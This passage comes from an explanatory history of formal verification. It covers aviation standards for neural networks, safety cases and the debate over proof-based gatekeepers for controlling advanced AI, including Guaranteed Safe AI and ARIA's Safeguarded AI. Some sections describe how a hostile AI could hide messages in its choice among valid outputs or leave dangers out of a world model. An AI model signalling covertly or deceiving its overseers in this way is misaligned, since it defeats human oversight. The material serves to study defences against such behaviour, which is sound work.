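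EASA and the aircraft-equipment maker Collins Aerospace tried out formal methods in a project called ForMuLA, using a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. According to EASA's summary of the April 2023 report, formal methods could help check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Intended behaviour included monotonicity, which might mean that signs of greater wear never lengthen the estimate. The engineers used statistical methods to judge the quality of the data. EASA concluded that the tools needed to scale better, especially for networks with many inputs.

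ForMuLA showed that proof works on a real industrial network, though the application was not very demanding, because mechanics use the network's estimate on the ground. Cofer, who works at Collins, thought that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs might eventually qualify for even the most critical functions. Formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing could justify this use. For functions whose failure would have minor consequences, Cofer proposed treating the network mostly as a black box and testing it. Vision networks in critical roles could not yet meet the objectives.

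Machine learning is most useful for vision, where proof is hardest. Cofer noted that simple tasks such as collision avoidance already have alternatives to neural networks, which mainly save memory or computing time. So the networks whose properties engineers can prove are often the easiest to replace.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications. It agreed with Collins on how to approve a small network that suggests a cruising altitude to pilots, who can ignore the recommendation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins described the network, its operating conditions and its training data, and supplied test results.

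The two regulators hope for a shared standard, which the European standards body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and its American counterpart SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE and SAE's joint committee began work in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation, reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE expects a companion document on use cases in June 2027.

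The draft covers only networks trained on labelled examples and then frozen. It also leaves out levels A and B, aviation's two most critical safety grades. The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises how developers build a network more than how they evaluate the one in the aircraft. This concern is serious because the same process can produce two networks with different faults.

EASA's guidance has changed faster than the standard. The agency proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported plans for a second proposal in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to more autonomous operation. After seven years of work, the committee has still not produced a standard for a frozen network,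 while AI companies replace their models about every two months. The comparison is a little unfair because one standard is supposed to serve many products, but it suggests that standards should not depend on a particular architecture or tool.

### Putting the evidence together

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence and assumptions. The ED-324 committee drew on AMLAS, a University of York method for building such arguments about learned components.

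For the taxiing aircraft, one claim might be that it stops before hitting any stationary obstacle. A proof can show that the braking program always stops in time if the detector reports the obstacle 75 metres away, the reaction takes at most a second and the brakes deliver 2 m/s². Other evidence has to support those three assumptions. Suppose tests suggest that the detector misses one obstacle in 10,000 and that the brakes fall short on one stop in 100,000, and that engineers have proved the reaction time. The chance of failing to stop is then at most

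$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} + \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \frac{11}{100{,}000}.$$

This holds even if the two failures tend to happen together. The proof removes one source of failure, but the detector accounts for ten of the remaining eleven parts, so another proof about the braking program would add nothing. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues argue more generally that a system is only as strong as its weakest component, and that most research verifies models instead of whole systems.

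A safety case also shows what to redo after a change. If engineers retrain the detector, the proof about braking still holds, but the figure of one in 10,000 no longer has any support. To re-establish it with 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 30,000 independent test encounters without a miss. If the new detector missed one obstacle in 1,000, the total risk would be about nine times as high, even with the braking program unchanged. Records from operation can also undermine the figure, for example by showing that the detector does worse at night than it did in tests. In either case, engineers need to update the safety case so that it still describes the aircraft accurately.

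How much evidence is enough remains a matter of judgement. NASA (2024) compiled evidence it considered relevant and necessary for learned aircraft components, but did not claim that this evidence was sufficient.

### When many checks hide a missing guarantee

A developer with a proof, a simulator, a red team and a monitor can look thorough but have no strong guarantee about anything important. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) offer the classification of methods in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* as a checklist for how diverse a system's safety measures are. Diversity helps only if the methods fail in different ways. Three independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of faults would together miss 0.1 per cent. But if 5 per cent of faults appear only in snow, and none of the checks includes snow, they will miss at least 5 per cent.

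More testing cannot always supply the missing evidence. Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. If a critical vision system came with a long list of tests, simulations and small proofs, reviewers could easily overlook that nothing on the list comes close to demonstrating such a low failure rate.

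Supporters of a mixed approach can reply that a single impressive proof can hide gaps just as easily. Bentley's proof of binary search did not account for integer overflow, and a proof about the braking program could distract from a poor detector. A good safety case makes such gaps easier to see, because engineers must give evidence for each claim and can trace the argument back to its weakest assumption.

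That reply seems right, but it works only if someone is willing to refuse approval when the evidence is too weak. EASA and the ED-324 committee have in effect done this by excluding levels A and B from their current guidance, so more evidence of the usual kinds won't get a learned component into the most critical roles while that guidance stands.

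## 2021–2025: the dispute over proof and advanced AI

Aviation regulators can keep neural networks out of critical roles because aircraft fly well without them. Many AI safety researchers doubt that society will have the same option with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, because companies are racing to build it. In the 2020s, some of these researchers began to argue over whether proof could keep such systems under control and whether it would be ready in time.

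### A certificate eight years late

In 2021 Quinn Dougherty, a programmer who enjoyed working with proof assistants, asked whether building better ones would help to prevent a catastrophe from AI. Part of the answer was a story set in 2045. Around 2035, researchers work out how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, using a training method called New Optimization. Within a few years, large organisations run their daily business on commercial products based on it. The programmers at the companies selling these products can turn the published method into code, but they never really understood the problems it was meant to solve. Under commercial pressure, they write programs that respond to errors by silently falling back on an older method instead of stopping. In 2043 somebody publishes a complete formal specification of New Optimization and shows how to certify a large project against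 it, but two years later nobody has done anything with the paper.

The case for working on proof tools then rests on three premises:

1. Theorists will produce a method worth certifying.
2. Companies will not implement it rigorously of their own accord.
3. An expert in formal verification can change what the companies do.

Dougherty thought the third was the weakest. The expert in the story can publish a paper but cannot make anyone use it, just as admirers of the programming language Haskell have failed to persuade most programmers to give up C and JavaScript. A well-funded organisation could make the certified version easier to adopt. But programmers' tools and habits change slowly, so if AI improved very fast, the organisation would have to start before anyone knew which method to certify.

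Dougherty estimated a two-thirds to three-quarters chance that better proof tools would not help. One reason was Hoare's 1995 admission that the world suffered little from the problems proof was meant to solve. The other was that disaster might come from the combined effect of many systems with slightly wrong goals, and reducing errors in their code would not prevent that.

In the story, the coverage delay is eight years. Dougherty noted that a paper in 2036 would have given a standards body time to act before the products came out. Transformers had something like that early paper. The first sound verifier for them appeared in February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made them a mass product. Companies still released unverified transformers, and had little choice, because the verifier worked only on tiny ones. Dougherty's story leaves out this size gap, since the method in its 2043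 paper already works on a complex project.

### Who spends the two years

Late in 2021, two researchers argued about whether formal methods would slow AI developers down. Koen Holtman, an independent researcher who had worked on formal methods at Eindhoven in the 1990s, followed the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's advice to write a program and its proof together instead of verifying finished code. The next line of the proof then often shows what the next line of code has to be. In Holtman's experience, this worked especially well for programs that run on several machines at once, where trial and error works badly. Holtman thought a useful safety proof would be worth two person-years of work, because an AI disaster could kill far more people than a plane crash.

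Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, thought this approach was about as impractical as checking the code afterwards. Even if it were ten or a hundred times faster than using a proof assistant, it would still be very slow by the standards of ordinary software, let alone machine learning. Shimi noted that the most advanced algorithms for programs that run across several machines are extremely hard to prove correct, even though they are shorter than a student's second or third project. Shimi also pointed out that most people building advanced AI did not expect a disaster. A two-year delay would tempt even a careful company to skip the proof, because it might lose the race to a less careful one.

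Holtman replied that researchers, not companies, would spend the two years, and would do so before anyone had built AGI. They would publish safety mechanisms that work with any learning algorithm, and a developer could then add these in far less than two years and without advanced mathematics. Holtman listed about a dozen such papers, several of them on AI systems that do not resist being interrupted or corrected. Holtman also argued that AI code is simpler than a web browser's, because a few lines of pseudocode can specify a learning algorithm.

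The argument from short code is weak, because a trained network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. The argument about who does the work is better, and with runtime monitors, a proof can remain valid after the model is replaced. But many of the theorems on Holtman's list describe idealised agents that maximise a stated quantity, so someone would still have to show that a trained network behaves like one of those agents.

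### Proofs that travel with the code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claimed that proof is the only way to be sure that people can control AGI. They built on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend this to hardware, so that AI chips, drones and DNA-synthesis machines would not run without a valid proof.

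They divided the work between people, AI and a small trusted program:

| Task | Who does it |
| --- | --- |
| Discover how to do something, usually by training a neural network | AI |
| Write the specification | People, with help from AI |
| Write ordinary code that does what the network learned to do | AI |
| Prove that the code meets the specification | AI |
| Check the proof | A small program that no AI may write |

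Nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. One checker, for the Metamath system, is about 300 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at writing proofs because a proof is hard to find but easy to recognise. If each step offers two choices, a 40-step proof is one of $2^{40}$ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. If the AI can first split the problem into two 20-step proofs, it searches only $2^{20} + 2^{20}$ candidates, or about two million. The finished system would generally not be a neural network, which they called controversial. They thought networks are valuable because they learn well, so translating what a network has learned into ordinary code should not make it perform worse.

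To argue that this is the only path, they use Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. If one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be a way to violate that property, and a sufficiently powerful hostile AI may well find it.

This argument is right for a machine that the axioms describe completely, since checking every state would be a proof. But such a proof could take longer than the age of the universe, so failing to find one is weak evidence of danger. The argument is a good reason to want proofs, but it does not show that anyone can get them. The theorem also does not guarantee that a real machine matches its axioms. Bentley's binary search, for example, crashed despite having a valid proof.

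### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out a broader version of the idea. Its 17 authors included Tegmark and Omohundro, along with several researchers whose earlier work shaped this field: Sanjit Seshia, Jeannette Wing, Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team, and Christian Szegedy, who had helped discover how easily tiny changes fool image classifiers.

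They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. Suppose an AI proposes settings for an electricity grid. The world model describes mathematically how the grid and its customers will respond. The safety specification might require that no line carries more than its rated load and that the chance of a blackout stays below a set limit. The verifier uses the world model to check that the settings meet the specification, and issues a certificate that others can check.

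Each part can be more or less rigorous:

| Part | A weak version | A stronger version | A very ambitious version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | A model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | Formal limits on particular kinds of behaviour | A complete formal statement of everything people want |
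| Verifier | Improvised tests | Tests with a known limit on how much they have missed | A sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough to read |

The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then a plan that the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps stays safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but 37 per cent for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes a new check.

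They also thought this approach would keep up with AI progress better than testing. A company has to repeat a thorough set of tests for each new AI system, but it could reuse a specification and a verification method, so each new system would take much less work to check. How much less depends on what the verifier checks. If it checks the AI itself, every retraining requires a new proof, and the full size gap still applies. If it works as a *gatekeeper*, checking each output before it takes effect, the company can replace the AI freely, but every output needs its own proof.

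Nora Ammann, another of the 17, described two refinements in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). The first reduces the amount of proof needed, much like a shield for a car. The gatekeeper has to prove only that, over the next two steps or so, a simple backup controller could still recover control, rather than that the AI's whole plan is safe. The second limits hidden messages. If 1,024 grid schedules all meet the specification, a hostile AI could encode ten bits of information in its choice among them. If it has to prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

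### Objections that faster proofs would answer

In 2024 two critics, Andrew Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, argued that these proposals promised far too much. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who made the case in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and, like Dalrymple and colleagues, wants a portfolio of safety methods. Some of the critics' objections concern the speed and power of proof tools, but others would still stand if a computer could prove any provable statement in a second.

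The objection about model weights belongs with the first kind. Hatfield-Dodds said that even a small model of a few billion parameters is far too large for any verifier, and that tools that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers produce irrelevant results. Omohundro largely agreed about transformers. Both position papers therefore proposed a gatekeeper between a network and its actions, so that nobody would have to verify the weights. The transformers in the 2026 competition were tiny, which supports Hatfield-Dodds on the state of the tools. An instant verifier that handled rounding correctly would remove the objection for any property that somebody could write down.

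Dickson also argued that AI would help too late. Dickson expected AI to be useful for proof, but thought building the models and specifications would be harder. Major help with those might come only from AI far more capable than people, and by then the danger would already have arrived.

Omohundro replied in 2024 that several experts expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, which would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The forecast was right and, if anything, too cautious, because by December 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But it concerned theorem proving, which Dickson had already expected AI to do well. Some of Ammann's evidence also concerned theorem proving, such as a rise in AI scores from 26 to 63 per cent in one year on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. WorldCoder, an AI system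 that writes programs describing its surroundings, was more relevant. Ammann expected such systems to suggest parts of a world model and look for mistakes in it, while people kept the final say.

Instant proofs would also bring Dougherty's certificate forward from 2043 to 2035, though developers could still ignore it.

### What would remain if proofs were instant

Dickson objected mainly that proofs are about symbols, while safety depends on what happens in the world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered faults in the program but not the parachute, the weather or a failed transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. If perfect proofs had removed that fifth, about 40 per cent of missions would still have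 failed.

Ammann answered that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is correct. A model that only sets an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature can support a proof that nothing overheats, even if it cannot predict the exact temperature. Neural network verifiers use bounds in the same way. A runtime monitor can check the model against reality and switch to a backup when they don't match.

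The same reply covers Dickson's point about missing data. Researchers at Google had spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that rate would take about a million times as much. A model that works with ranges doesn't need an exact starting point, but if the ranges have to be very wide, it may be too vague to prove anything useful. One reader of Ammann's reply called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind were feasible, but thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea.

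Omohundro answered that engineers should design systems they can verify, so they don't need a method that works on every possible machine. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that keep their circuits within conditions where the models are reliable, and other engineers have similar rules. This is a good answer for chips, brakes and locks, but it helps much less with things that engineers do not design, such as a human body or the mind of somebody reading a chatbot's advice. Another reader, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology.

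Ammann had already conceded much of this, saying that the approach does not suit chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. It suits well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. The proposal is much more believable when limited to such systems, but it then leaves out most of what people use AI for now.

Martinez Suñe also corrected Dickson's claim that supporters mostly hoped to guarantee a failure rate of zero, noting that Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that set an acceptable probability of harm. The correction is fair, but a calculated probability depends on the world model as much as a proof of zero failures does. Hatfield-Dodds thought that the world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches reality, and wanted researchers to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong instead. Ammann responded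 that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect them.

Dickson's last objection was that a proof applies to a design, and a customer cannot easily tell whether the actual machine matches that design. The machine could have a hidden fault or a factory-installed back door. If a chatbot runs on a distant server, the customer cannot even see the machine. Ammann suggested cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering. These would help, but the customer would then have to trust the hardware's maker.

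Hatfield-Dodds doubted that verified tools could replace general-purpose AI, because ordinary code would not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that if a company released an AI that only answered questions, somebody would turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a robot should do next and carrying out the answer.

Tegmark and Omohundro had argued that translating a network into code need not reduce its performance, but companies have kept releasing neural networks, so there is little evidence for this yet. Omohundro agreed that it is easy to turn a tool into an agent with a loop, and saw this as a reason to protect the machines and networks that an agent could attack. However, gatekeepers work only where people install them. Omohundro also worried that even models small enough to run on a phone might do harm, which would make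 it much harder to control every AI by controlling data centres. Dougherty's third premise applies here too, because having a proof does not ensure that anyone will adopt it.

### The machine that makes DNA

Both critics used the example of a machine that makes DNA to order. They disagreed with the supporters partly because people had proposed at least four different things for such a machine to prove.

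| What the proof has to show | Who suggested it | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The design is safe for humans | Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | A model of what any DNA could do in a human body |
| The risk of harmful use is below a set limit | Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | A model of how molecules cause disease |
| A virus with this DNA cannot enter human cells | Ammann, 2025 | A model of how proteins interact at the surface of a cell |
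| The sequence is on an approved list | Omohundro, 2025 | The list, and the machine's own hardware and software |

Hatfield-Dodds said that the first proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson noted that in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even the ability to produce proofs instantly would not help, because nobody has a model of the human body to use in them.

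Ammann replied that ruling out infection is enough. Software would pair each protein the virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether the pair could let the virus in. Ten viral proteins and 3,000 human surface proteins would give 30,000 pairs, each involving only a tiny patch of cell membrane. Ammann acknowledged that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies and that parts of the wider plan were too hard for current technology. The test would also miss some dangers. Dickson had pointed out that DNA can do harm if someone inserts it directly into a cell, whether or not the virus can enter cells itself.

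Omohundro said that the 2023 paper had never proposed an automatic judgement of which DNA is safe. A board of experts would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. That doesn't fit well with the paper's own wording, which required designs to be "provably safe for humans", so the critics had read it reasonably. But the approved list is a much better proposal. Its main software rule could be as short as this:

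```
if sequence in approved_list:
    make(sequence)
else:
    refuse()
```

Like the proof about a car's shield, a proof about this program would still hold however many new models were released. The hard question is which sequences are safe, and the board has to answer it without a proof. The board could also become a bottleneck, because if AI systems designed thousands of new proteins a week, the machine would refuse each one until the board had reviewed it.

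### What ARIA tried and then changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched in 2024. The original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work behind a mathematical gatekeeper, for example in energy networks and clinical trials. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through such gatekeepers. ARIA (2024) split the work into three areas: building tools for modelling and proof, developing machine learning for the gatekeeper, and applying the gatekeeper. It opened with a £3.5 million call for the first area.

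AI progress led ARIA to drop the second area, machine learning, before its main phase began. ARIA had set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to do the work. Its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) required proposals by 1 October 2025 for work running from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Eight weeks after the deadline, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would no longer invest in specialised AI systems and would build more powerful tools for general AI systems to use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page now lists the machine-learning area as cancelled. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann now directs the programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

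In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the changes. AI had improved faster than expected, so the £18 million went to tools instead. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. The first reason is good news for people who want more proofs, because general-purpose AI can now do work that ARIA had expected to pay for separately. The second is close to what Dougherty feared in 2021, because the technique may work without anyone agreeing to require it.

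The programme's first target is now cybersecurity, where the critics' objections are weakest. A program's behaviour is much easier to model than a human body's, and engineers can write precise rules about who may read a file. ARIA is asking teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each finished system. Recent Claude models have been released roughly eight weeks apart, so a team could in principle switch to a newer AI for each cycle. The programme still plans to take on physical systems such as power grids later, when the tools have improved.

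The planned tools are meant for many AI agents working at once. Ammann describes a shared database that accepts a change only if it comes with a valid proof, and that rechecks only what the change affects. This selective rechecking resembles Infer's way of saving work, applied to proofs. As AI does more of the proving, errors in the specifications and assumptions become the main remaining risk, so the programme also funds ways for people to inspect both. The thesis still lists as unsolved Dickson's question of whether a proof belongs to the system in front of the user.

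Ammann also writes that the benefit from AI will depend on how reliable and well aligned the systems are. A checker can reject a false proof from a dishonest AI, but it cannot detect that the AI has left a dangerous possibility out of a world model it suggested, and the people reviewing the model might also miss the omission.

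## 2025–2026: AI systems that write proofs and verifiers

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 that AI should write proofs and a small program should check them, but AI could not yet do this for real software. By the end of 2026, AI systems had written machine-checked proofs about open-source libraries, cryptographic routines and the code behind the Signal messaging app.

### Propose, reject, retry

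The basic method is a loop. A language model proposes a proof, and a proof assistant checks it. If the proof assistant rejects it, the model reads the error message and tries again. The midpoint calculation from binary search makes a small example in Lean:

```
theorem mid_ok (low high : Nat) (h : low ≤ high) :
    low ≤ (low + high) / 2 ∧ (low + high) / 2 ≤ high := by
  omega
```

The text before `:= by` is the claim that the midpoint stays between `low` and `high`. The whole proof is `omega`, a built-in procedure for inequalities between whole numbers. If the model had first tried `rfl`, which proves that two expressions are equal by calculating both, Lean would have rejected it with an error message, since this theorem is not an equation.

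A model that keeps rewriting a program until it passes ten tests may end up with one that works only on those ten. A sound proof checker, however, accepts a proof only if it covers every case, so a valid proof on the thousandth attempt is as good as one on the first. Kleppmann therefore considered proofs one of the best uses for language models, even though the models often make things up.

But the loop improves only the proof, not the statement. This theorem is true because `Nat` stands for whole numbers with no upper limit, but the Java line it seems to describe can still overflow.

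### From ten minutes to three weeks

In 2025, the loop still needed an expert in charge. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Mike Dodds used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to translate a 2009 paper he had co-written into Lean. The paper concerns the permissions that parallel parts of a program hold. Claude wrote a plan, stated each theorem with a placeholder for its proof, and filled in the proofs later. Each request took five to ten minutes. One choice of data structure made a necessary theorem false. Claude's first attempt to replace the structure throughout the theory failed, and its second succeeded under Dodds' close supervision.

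With about half the plan finished and 2,535 lines written, Dodds thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. Claude often kept repeating a failed strategy. Its most serious mistakes were rarer. It would misunderstand a concept, record the misunderstanding in a comment, and rely on that comment later. Lean could not catch this, because it accepts a valid definition even if it doesn't mean what its author intended. More than half the code consisted of definitions, and Dodds trusted them much less than the theorems.

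In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Proofs would become far cheaper to produce, and demand would rise because people would rather get a proof that AI-written code works than review it all themselves. Kleppmann expected AI to write proofs without a specialist's guidance within a few years. The main obstacle would then be cultural, because engineers would have to realise that proof had become practical.

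AI systems quickly came to need less human guidance. In February 2026, Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, used AI to translate all 1,276 statements in the textbook Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean. This took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years without AI.

*A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Claude formalised a new result in financial mathematics in Isabelle almost alone that summer. Traytel, a computer scientist, picked a subject unfamiliar enough to remove the urge to check the work every hour. Claude Fable 5 worked until it reached its usage limit, and Claude Opus 5 then continued from Fable's notes. Traytel mostly told them to keep going and sometimes suggested looking for existing proofs to build on. After three weeks they had a finished proof of more than 100,000 lines.

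### Every input instead of millions

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far bigger project, carried out with Theorem. Its authors include Dino Distefano, who had worked on Infer, and Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had proved how accurate some tiny transformers were.

The project started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source libraries on huge numbers of random inputs. Each library comes with small test programs, which look roughly like this:

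```
int test_one_input(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_document(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

OSS-Fuzz repeatedly runs a program on different inputs and reports any crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem automatically converted these tests into specifications. Each specification requires the program to exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that Claude proved the requirement for 239 test programs in 123 libraries.

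This was a clever way to get specifications, because the libraries' developers had already decided what to test. How much each proof establishes depends on the test's assertions, which are conditions in the code that must be true for the program to continue. If a test compresses a file, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, the proof shows that the result will match for every permitted file. If a test has no assertions, the proof shows only that the code doesn't crash.

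Proof attempts also expose bugs. For example, if a program copies a name into a 64-byte space, Claude has to prove that the name always fits. If nothing in the program guarantees this, Claude cannot complete the proof. Claude found and repaired hundreds of errors that random testing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, which could write past the end of a reserved block of memory (a buffer overflow). When Claude had to repair a library first, the proof covers the repaired code, not the version people were already using.

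The proofs are about the compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Anthropic and Theorem compiled the libraries for RISC-V, a processor design that few PCs or phones use. The same library compiled for a phone is a different program and needs its own proof. The test programs run on a single thread, so the proofs do not cover errors caused by parallel tasks interfering with each other. The proofs also assume that the mathematical models of the processor and of Linux are accurate.

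Other groups soon published proofs about compiled code for more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) covers code for x86 processors, which most PCs use. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on code for the processors used in phones. Verified Garbage (2026) announced a cryptography library written entirely by AI.

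| Project | Date in 2026 | Processors | What the proofs establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 22 October | RISC-V | 239 test programs never crash on inputs under 64 MB |
| Leip | 30 October | 64-bit x86 | How one complete Linux program behaves from start to finish |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 10 November | 64-bit Arm | Signal's main secrecy and authentication properties |
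| Verified Garbage | 28 November | Six families | Each routine matches its specification, and its running time reveals no secrets |

The last two projects prove much more than the absence of crashes. A program could satisfy Anthropic and Theorem's specification and still let one customer read another's files. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of finding such errors with language models, and says they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. The project with Theorem did include one stronger result, a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published standard.

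### Proofs that nobody types

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the size of the Anthropic project in its headline, but OpenNET puts it at about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof had about 23 lines for each line of C.

These ratios are not directly comparable. One line of C usually compiles to several machine instructions. At five instructions per line, Claude's proofs would come to about 167 lines per line of C. But the seL4 proof established far more, showing that the kernel does what its specification requires. The seL4 team also had good reason to keep the proof short, because they had to maintain every line by hand.

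Reported line counts can vary widely even for a single project. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced over three million lines of proof, while the technical report on the same work gives about 6.5 million. For CompCert, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives eight lines of proof per line of compiler, while Leroy's figures give five to six. Proof length was a fair guide to effort when people wrote the proofs, but now that AI writes them, the amount people still have to read matters more.

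### What people still have to read

The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. In Google DeepMind's system, one AI agent writes the specifications under human guidance, and others search for proofs on their own. Lean then checks each proof against the approved specification, so a proof-writing agent cannot make its task easier by weakening the statement it has to prove. The work covers a program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

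At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read those 26,000 lines. That is almost as long as the usual interval between Claude models. Most of the lines shouldn't need rereading when the code changes, though, because Signal's security goals and the Arm instruction set change much more slowly than the code. The s2n team also divided its proofs into parts that change slowly and parts that change with the code.

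In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. They discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of Anthropic's programming toolkits in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it does not establish that the toolkit is correct. Claude wrote a model of the code, and a proof about the model does not cover places where the two differ. Amazon's engineers had the same problem with their TLA+ designs.

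A specification can also be wrong in a way that is easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n \ge 3.$$

In Lean, zero is a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, which would eventually expose the mistake. An error that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and the mistake can go unnoticed.

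Even finding out what a proof covers can take work. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed it did. Another AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions it needs take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

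This revives part of De Millo and colleagues' argument from 1979, because people still have to read the specifications. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) points out that people trusted seL4 and CompCert partly because experts had reviewed them and built other systems on them, and that this cannot happen for every program AI verifies. Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties that have been proved.

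SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In October 2025, its makers announced a partnership to verify the correctness of all its core components. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, May 2026) explains that the proofs had established some strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

Kleppmann had expected writing specifications to become the main difficulty, but saw this as progress because specifications are much easier to write than proofs. AI can also explain a formal specification in ordinary language, though the explanation may lose details. Some changes need no new specification because the old program can serve as one. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how an AI agent from the company Harmonic proved that a faster version of some arithmetic code always gives the same results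 as the original. This works well for optimisation, but not for changes meant to alter what the program does.

### A bug in the checker

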